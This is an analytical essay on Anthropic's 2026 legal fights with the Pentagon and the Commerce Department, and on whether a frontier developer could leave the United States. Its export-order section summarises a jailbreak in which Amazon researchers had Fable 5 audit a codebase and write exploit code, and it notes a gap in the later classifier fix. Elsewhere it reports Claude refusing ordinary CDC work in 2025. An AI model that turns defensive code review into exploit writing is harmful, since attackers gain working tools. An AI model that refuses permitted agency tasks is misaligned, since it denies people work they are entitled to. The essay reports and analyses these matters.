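Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed history. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always forbade the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human in control.

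In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Congress had written surveillance law before AI made so much more surveillance possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in all its AI contracts.

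The two sides may not have wanted very different things. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was mainly about who would decide which uses were allowed. Anthropic's terms were a check from outside the government. Under an "all lawful uses" term, government lawyers decide what is lawful until a court disagrees, and Executive Order 14215 binds those lawyers to the president's and attorney general's reading of the law.

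### The ban of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused, or possibly to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th.

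At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would prevent a company that makes aircraft for the military from using Claude even for payroll.

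Huamani (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater".

Civilian agencies acted just as fast. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible. The Pentagon wrote down its reasons only afterwards, in a four-page risk memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, dated 2 March, the next working day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and said they were "very close".

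### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in 2010 to keep hostile suppliers out of sensitive military computer systems. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) is broader, covering "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation.

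Companies challenge designations under the 2010 law in a federal trial court, and designations under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic sued in both on 9 March.

The California case moved faster. On 26 March, four weeks after the ban, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the judge decides the case. It blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's wider boycott and the designation under the 2010 law, but left the Pentagon free to replace Claude by lawful means. The government obeyed the order and appealed it without asking for an emergency suspension.

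The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while it considered the case. The United States was fighting Iran at the time. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges gave less weight to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company than to the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI in wartime. The court did agree to expedite the case and heard argument on 19 May, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

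### Lin's ruling of 27 August

In her 59-page final ruling, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. Much of her evidence came from officials' own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found no sign that anyone in the government had considered Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public.

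The Pentagon's technical argument also failed. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. Michael repeated the warning to the court on 17 March but left it out of his next statement a week later. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version.

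Anthropic could have corrected the mistake in a short meeting if the Pentagon had told it about the concern. Partly for this reason, Lin also found a violation of due process, the right to notice and a chance to respond before the government imposes a penalty. She held that the 2010 law does not cover a supplier that insists on contract terms, and that it gave Hegseth no power to order a boycott. She set the designation aside, granted a permanent injunction and refused to delay it by even seven days.

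But Lin found that Anthropic had not proved its separate claim that the president has no authority to tell every agency to stop using a company's products. Trump's ban therefore failed because of his motive and the lack of notice, both of which a future president could avoid. If he gave Anthropic a month's warning, cited reliability and did not post his opinions on social media, a court would find the same ban much harder to strike down.

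### Why the designation survived

On 3 September, a week after Lin's ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". The post was confusing but accurate, because Lin had set aside only the designation under the 2010 law. The designation under the 2018 law was before the D.C. Circuit, which had declined to suspend it. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) presented the post as a contradiction of the judge. This dispute looks different from the lawsuits in which judges found the administration violating their orders, since Lin wrote that the government had complied with her first injunction for more than five months.

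The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September, with two Trump appointees in the majority. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude, in the sense of the 2018 law, when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought they did not matter, because the law applies to what a supplier does, whatever its motives.

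Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, whom George H. W. Bush appointed, dissented. She thought the words "otherwise manipulate", which follow "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. Under a broader reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces terms the government dislikes, even lawful terms applied in good faith.

Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "adversary" in 2010, which supports the majority's reading, but that reading has strange results. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that a software firm could also count as a supply-chain risk if it can send out updates or cut off a customer for not paying.

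The two courts agreed that Anthropic had not acted with hostile intent, but they disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract dispute, since it had tolerated years of Amodei's advocacy and kept negotiating after he published more of it. Lin inferred retaliation because the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Both explanations are probably partly right. A contract dispute explains why the Pentagon wanted Claude out of its own systems, but not why the boycott would require an aircraft maker's payroll office to give it up. The D.C. Circuit did not have to explain the boycott because it was reviewing only the narrower designation.

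| Government action | What it would do | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Stop every federal agency from using Anthropic's products | Lin's injunction blocks it |
| Hegseth's boycott, 27 February | Stop military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic | Lin's injunction blocks it |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Exclude Anthropic from supplying national security systems | Lin set it aside |
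| Designation under the 2018 law | Remove Claude from Pentagon systems and from contractors' defence work | In force; the D.C. Circuit upheld it |

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, claiming that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case, because the circuit has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

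### The case for the Pentagon

The government's main argument is that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Voters can remove a president who uses force badly, but not a software company's chief executive. If a company decides which lawful missions its product may support, commanders have to plan around its views. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the military would need to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Troops defending a base against a swarm of drones may not have time to make that call.

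The Pentagon also had reason to worry about depending on one company. In remarks quoted in Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded" on one AI vendor for classified work. Government lawyers argued that an AI model is too large and opaque for the military to inspect as it would hardware. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that national security must not end judicial review. But he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a vendor keeps control over lawful uses.

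These are good reasons for the Pentagon to stop buying Claude. Nobody in the case disputed its right to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover. The veto argument also partly supports the narrower designation. If a contractor builds Claude into a targeting system, the Pentagon may be bound by Anthropic's restrictions without having agreed to them. But the argument cannot justify a ban at agencies with no military role, or a boycott by everyone who sells to the military.

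"Veto" also exaggerates Anthropic's power over the versions the military was using. The two limits were contract terms, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off. The Pentagon's argument about training is stronger, because Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some tasks. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered such refusals in the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had done anything malicious.

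The government's behaviour makes it hard to believe that it feared sabotage. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The military also used Claude in the war with Iran, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Continued use during a phase-out is weak evidence, because replacing software takes time, but it is much harder to explain why an agency would start using a new model from a company the government suspected of sabotage.

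Judges have sensible reasons to defer to the executive on national security. They know less than generals about what an army needs, and a mistake in wartime can kill people, whereas a company's lost sales are only a financial loss. But the government can describe almost any dispute over frontier AI as a matter of national security. If judges defer whenever it does, developers will have the least protection when they need it most. Lin's approach seems better. She checked whether officials had behaved as if they believed their own warning, without claiming to know more about warfare than the Pentagon.

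### What Anthropic lost while it waited

Customers start looking for other suppliers before a court reaches a final judgment. Before Lin's first injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries about the ban. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has no role in defence. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

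Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic says its exclusion has cost it billions in missed business. No court has confirmed that figure. Even if Anthropic won completely, it would probably not recover the money, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts block or set aside an agency's action but not award damages for it.

The schedule in Washington was worse for Anthropic than the one in California. On 5 March the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Claude. The D.C. Circuit had agreed to move quickly, but it ruled more than three weeks after that deadline. Even if Anthropic had won, the military would already have had time to replace Claude, and no judge would have ordered it to switch back.

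The surviving designation may also have a wider effect in practice than its wording requires. It bars contractors from using Claude "as part of the performance" of a defence contract, and lawyers disagree about whether that includes a company-wide human resources tool. Contractors have little to gain from using Claude where the rule is unclear. National Law Review expects some to drop Anthropic's products entirely, so the lawful designation may cause part of the boycott that Lin struck down.

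Anthropic could afford the dispute. By September investors reportedly valued it at more than $900 billion, which made the D.C. Circuit sceptical that the supply-chain-risk label had damaged its reputation. On 19 November the company listed its shares in a record-breaking offering. The next day Michael told CNBC that it was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. A start-up with one large defence customer would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms immediately, and the dispute would never have become public.

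This makes the effect on other firms hard to measure. Someone in the contracting industry told Nextgov/FCW in April that companies feared officials would judge them on past decisions and public stances instead of their work, according to Washington Technology. Trade associations told Lin that their members expected similar treatment without any findings or process. The Commerce Department's June order against two Claude models made companies more nervous. An industry council welcomed Lin's ruling because it removed uncertainty, but the D.C. Circuit restored it four weeks later. The full title of *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from CCIA, another technology trade association, also refers to the uncertainty for contractors.

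### Punishing a company through procurement

A government can punish an AI developer by refusing to buy from it and telling its contractors to do the same. This is easier than seizing the developer's weights or raiding its offices, because officials need no judge's permission and the government is normally free to choose its suppliers. It is also harder to challenge, since the company has to prove why officials acted. Most large American developers want government business, so the threat applies to nearly all of them.

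American courts protected Anthropic from the worst effects of the blacklisting. A single judge blocked a presidential order within four weeks, and the government obeyed her. A company in Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen could not expect similar protection after a dispute with its country's military. On this evidence, at least for an American company with very good lawyers, the United States is still a much safer host than the Gulf monarchies or China.

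In the immigration detention cases, officials broke court orders, and judges needed better ways to enforce them. The designation that survived points to a different weakness. The Pentagon had a second law available, and two of three appeals judges agreed that it allowed the designation. If they were right, Congress had given the executive this power, so this part of the dispute was not executive overreach and stronger judicial enforcement would not help. Congress would have to narrow the law, for example by limiting it to adversaries or by requiring the Pentagon to hear from an American company before designating it.

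If the full D.C. Circuit instead sides with Henderson, the Pentagon will have enforced an unlawful designation for most of a year. The outcome may make little difference to a developer deciding whether to refuse a government demand, because either way it should expect to spend months on the blacklist before learning whether the designation was lawful.

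## The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two Claude models

On 12 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court, the Commerce Department used export law to bar all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's newest models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether it was lawful.

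### From launch to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. A person close to Anthropic said that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

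At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model. US citizens and permanent residents could still use the models, but many Anthropic employees could not. The restriction applied "until further notice", with civil and criminal penalties for breaking it, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026) by the law firm HSF Kramer.

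Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access to both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An internet address can show roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Company staff and officials then met almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. On 30 June, after Anthropic had added a new safeguard and government researchers had tested it, he lifted the controls on both models.

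| Dates in 2026 | Who could use the models without a licence | Whom Anthropic served |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | Anyone Anthropic accepted | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a few trusted partners |
| 12 to 26 June | US citizens, permanent residents and US companies, but not their foreign staff | Nobody |
| 26 to 30 June | The same, plus foreign staff of approved organisations for Mythos 5 | Fable 5: nobody. Mythos 5: approved organisations |
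| From 1 July | Anyone Anthropic accepted | Fable 5: the public. Mythos 5: a set of US organisations |

### The legal basis of the letter

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, a tool Commerce had earlier used to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Such letters take effect immediately, and officials do not have to invite comments first.

The letter relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a supplier to get a licence for specific exports if it sees an unacceptable risk that the items will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets officials place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national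 security.

The order was lawful only if all of the following were true:

1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are items that the export rules cover.
2. Anthropic exports such an item when it answers a foreigner's prompt.
3. There was an unacceptable risk that a military intelligence agency in one of the listed countries would get the models.
4. That risk justified a licence requirement for every foreign national in the world.

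The government's strongest argument is about the risk. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give that argument some factual basis, and Chinese companies had already shown that they could get Claude accounts through other countries. But the firm knows of no precedent for using these provisions against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The order covered even people unlikely to be military intelligence agents, such as a Canadian programmer fixing a legal database.

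It is also unclear whether the export rules cover a whole model. They cover "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Even the unenforced Diffusion Rule covered only a model's weights.

On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether Lutnick had completed the consultation between departments and the public notice that the act requires before officials identify an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, later told Congress that there had been no review by other departments and that none was required.

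### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The weakest part of the legal case is the claim that API access is an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that a company does not export software by letting people use it remotely, as long as it hands over no technology or source code. So an engineer in Toronto can run a design program on a server in Ohio without the owner needing an export licence, because she receives only the drawings. American cloud companies relied on these opinions for years, and the bureau still had them on its website when Lutnick sent his letter.

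The bureau had also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not count as receiving it, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls treating this as a release of the model "a considerable stretch." Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, goes further and argues that there was no export to restrict.

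The House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law did not cover it. But legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, so the bureau's own opinions are better evidence.

The order could be defended as a guard against distillation, which can give a foreign lab some of a model's abilities without the weights. But ordinary software raises a similar problem, because engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code (the version a computer runs) to source code (the version programmers wrote). The deemed-export rule still exempts object code, so the possibility of copying something with great effort has not been enough to make access an export.

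A better defence of the order is that the model's answers may be controlled technology. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a hacking tool that is itself under export control, the user has certainly received that answer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this defence arguable, but points out that it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers. The legal question would then depend on how serious the weakness in Fable 5 was, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick did not use this defence in his letter, since he restricted the models as a whole and named no type of answer.

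Rozenshtein called the legal basis "plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who had read the letter were mostly more sceptical. They seem to have the better argument about ordinary users, and if they are right, the order was executive overreach. Commerce had a stronger case regarding Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, since access to weights probably counts as a release. But those employees included some of the people the company needed to fix the problem.

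### How serious the weakness was

The government acted on a report from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

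Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, describes the flaws the company had seen in a demonstration as minor and already known. After later tests, the company reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in playing the problem down, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could check these claims.

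Some independent experts also thought the government had overreacted. In an open letter of 14 June, more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals asked it to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a researcher who had reviewed the findings and said Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

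Officials and their allies described a much more serious weakness. David Sacks, until recently the White House's adviser on AI, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and imposed export controls only after the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an unnamed official told Axios much the same. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence by the time of the order. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company that thought the weakness trivial might well have declined to withdraw its best product over it.

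The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. When a member of Congress asked Kessler about the report in July, he would neither confirm nor deny it, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests models. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the original and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it is hard to see which evaluation justified such a drastic order.

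The fix also suggests that the danger was small. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses such requests, the new safeguard does little to hinder an attacker.

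### A security decision or a punishment

Someone defending the order can fairly reply that nobody knew all this on 12 June. Officials had a report from a credible company that a model available to hundreds of millions of people could be used for hacking. If they had waited and the report had been right, attackers could have used the model in the meantime. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out this case from the point of view of an export lawyer, for whom the cautious course is to stop the export first and settle the technical merits later.

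Anthropic had also spent months warning about its own technology. It had held back an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. Two days before the order, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block models that present unacceptable risks. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if a company calls its product a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Girnus's remark is a little unfair, since Amodei had asked for outside testing and protection against political favouritism, and Anthropic got neither.

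*The Anthropic episode*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order was really a safety decision and that export control was probably the only legal tool immediately available. On this reading, the ban on foreigners was a side effect. An official who wanted the model offline had no law that directly authorized this, but could get the same result with a law about foreigners.

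People who saw the order as punishment pointed to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the controls and said they proved he had been right to remove the company from his department. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. The administration had also just allowed Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China, which was hard to reconcile with barring a British hospital from using an American chatbot. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or "extreme national-security hawkery".

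A badly handled security decision seems the likelier explanation. The controls ended soon after Anthropic fixed the specific weakness, and on 26 June OpenAI limited the release of its own new model at the government's request. Hegseth's comments show he was pleased, but not that he made the decision. Judge Lin had officials' memos and emails in the Pentagon case, but no judge examined comparable evidence here.

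Lutnick faced very few constraints. Other departments help decide on export licences, but they don't have to approve the letter that makes a company need one. In his second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time". When he lifted the controls, he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). "Alignment" could mean here that the model was safer or that the company was more obedient.

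While Anthropic needed Lutnick's permission to operate, it also promised the government expanded early access to its most capable new models, staff to help with testing and a large allocation of computing power. The company says these commitments partly continue earlier work, and they may well be good policy. But no statute required them, and Anthropic was in a poor position to bargain while its best product was offline. Kessler told Congress that other developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

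### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The first court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that makes software for lawsuits. The company used Fable 5 to build and run its product, and its developers work in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to set the order aside. The company also signalled that it would ask for an injunction.

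Legion argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model on someone else's servers. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion also claimed the government had exceeded both the Export Control Reform Act and the 1977 emergency powers law. The emergency law protects "informational materials", such as books and films, from government restrictions, and Legion said Fable 5 and its answers qualify. If they do, officials could not reissue the ban under that law.

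Export controls are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so it is easier to claim that officials went beyond the statute than that they weighed the evidence badly. Legion's choice of arguments reflects this. Legion also had to show that it could not wait. According to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ban sparks lawsuit against US Commerce Department* (2026), Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" on the grounds that a small AI company cannot win back the ground it loses during a suspension.

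Lutnick lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. Sawicki (2026), in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, reported on 7 July that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims. No court reached the merits. Legion might have tried to continue, since lifting controls that the government could reimpose doesn't always end a lawsuit, but a start-up that has regained access to a model has little reason to pay lawyers to settle a point of principle.

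Even a quick judge would have ruled too late. Lin issued her first injunction against the Pentagon's blacklisting 17 days after Anthropic sued. At that speed, Legion would have won its injunction on 10 July, ten days after the controls had ended. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again, against Anthropic or anyone else, and judges may never rule on it if each order lasts only two or three weeks.

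### Designing a better access control

Most of the order's critics did not object to the government having some power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic explicitly supports such a power, provided it is based in statute and follows a fair process. The harder question is how to write a rule that officials can use in an emergency but cannot easily abuse.

Nationality was a poor test for this danger. A criminal with an American passport could legally have kept using Fable 5, while an Australian bank's security team could not. If the jailbreak was serious, the model should have gone offline for Americans too, and if it was not, there was no reason to cut off foreigners. A nationality test is also burdensome to apply. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that many companies build models into their own software, so an employer might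 have to control which of its staff and contractors can reach a restricted model, even through a sales tool.

A rule based on conduct would require the developer to block certain requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. This would restrict the American criminal but not the bank. However, it depends on filters, which Amazon's researchers got past. It is probably best to judge the public by conduct and check identity only for models like Mythos 5, which have few safeguards and few users.

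The first letter did not exempt allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but three days after the launch its British staff could not legally use the model. At the end of June, Anthropic was still negotiating to restore Mythos 5 to foreign partners who had been using it to find security flaws in their own systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that a week before the order, Trump had signed a memorandum telling national security agencies to make sure no company could switch off an AI system that American forces depend on. Allied governments worry that Washington could cut off AI systems they depend on, and European politicians quickly cited the episode as a reason to rely less on American suppliers.

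Exempting whole countries would bring back the problems of the Diffusion Rule, which never explained why Spain was in the favoured group and Portugal was not. It would be easier to exempt named organisations, such as allied cybersecurity agencies and power grid operators, and to do so before an emergency. The exemption would be much more useful if Commerce had to give reasons and some warning before removing an organisation.

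Warning the developer is harder, because attackers can use the weakness during the notice period. But ninety minutes was too short for Anthropic to do anything except cut off access. The government could instead send the developer the evidence confidentially and allow two days for a fix, unless an official certifies in writing that even this delay would be dangerous. A dated warning would also have settled whether Anthropic refused to act.

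Lutnick named a risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no facts to support it. Some of the evidence may have been secret, but officials can show secret evidence to a judge and to company staff with security clearances. Officials would also need a standard for judging that evidence. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easily others can find them. By the company's account, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. A developer shouldn't grade its own model, but any official who used these criteria would at least have to check what rival models can do, which is one of the things the House members asked about. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish thresholds that apply to every developer once it knows which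 capabilities worry it.

A time limit would be the simplest improvement. If emergency orders expired after 14 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence, Lutnick would have had to justify his by 26 June, when he began to relax it anyway. A limit would also make it harder to keep a model offline as leverage in unrelated negotiations. But officials might renew orders automatically, as presidents often do with national emergencies.

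Time limits therefore work best when someone outside Commerce must also review each order. Requiring approval from other departments would catch some mistakes, but those departments all answer to the president. A court could check each order within a few days, in secret if necessary, without waiting for a customer to sue. Judges know little about jailbreaks and tend to defer on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Pentagon case, but they can ask whether officials tested other models and whether the statute covers what the officials did. Congress would also need to let the court finish its review even if officials withdraw the order. Otherwise, they could avoid an unfavourable ruling by lifting the controls first.

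## Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026, some Europeans called for the company to move to Europe. If developers could leave the United States, governments that wanted to host them would have a reason to behave well. But most of a frontier developer's chips and money are in the United States, and the president could probably stop the developer from moving them abroad.

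### What Britain offered and what it got

The British government wanted Anthropic to expand in Britain rather than move there entirely. On 5 April, the Financial Times reported that officials had drawn up proposals ranging from a larger London office to a second stock listing. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office supported the proposals, and officials planned to present them to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a visit in late May (Shah, 2026, *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says*). Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, also wrote to Amodei, promising a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment" (City AM, *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*).

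Anthropic took London office space for 800 people when it had a little over 200 staff there, Eastern Eye reports. City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub* reports that the expansion followed the British government's efforts to attract the company, but Anthropic might well have expanded anyway. OpenAI, which had made its own deal with the Pentagon, announced a London office for 544 people a few days earlier. Both companies had already been looking for more space in Dublin, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Seek More Office Space to Expand in Europe* (2025).

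The proposed second listing in London did not happen. PYMNTS reported that someone familiar with the talks had called it aspirational and unlikely. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November and appointed a platform to reach British investors, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* warn that this route may discourage other US-listed companies from seeking a second listing in London.

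Neither proposal would have freed Anthropic from US law, because its parent company would have stayed American. Offices are also the easiest part of a developer to move. OpenAI paused its main data-centre project in Britain a week before it announced its London office, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*.

### Chips and capital

People who want Anthropic in Europe tend to think of it as a group of engineers who could work anywhere. Leicht, in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, an essay of March 2026, replies that a frontier developer depends mainly on the computing power it can get in the next year or two. Anthropic was due to get about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single 2.2 GW campus in the United States. All the public supercomputers in the EU's EuroHPC programme had roughly 57,000 AI chips between them:

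1,000,000 ÷ 57,000 ≈ 17.5

This comparison is crude, because a Trainium2 chip is slower than the best chips in the European machines and faster than the older ones. It also leaves out private data centres, where Anthropic would be more likely to rent. But Segal's figures for the American and Chinese shares of global computing power leave only about 10 percent for all other countries. American cloud companies also own much of Europe's private capacity, so Anthropic would still depend on firms that have to obey the US government.

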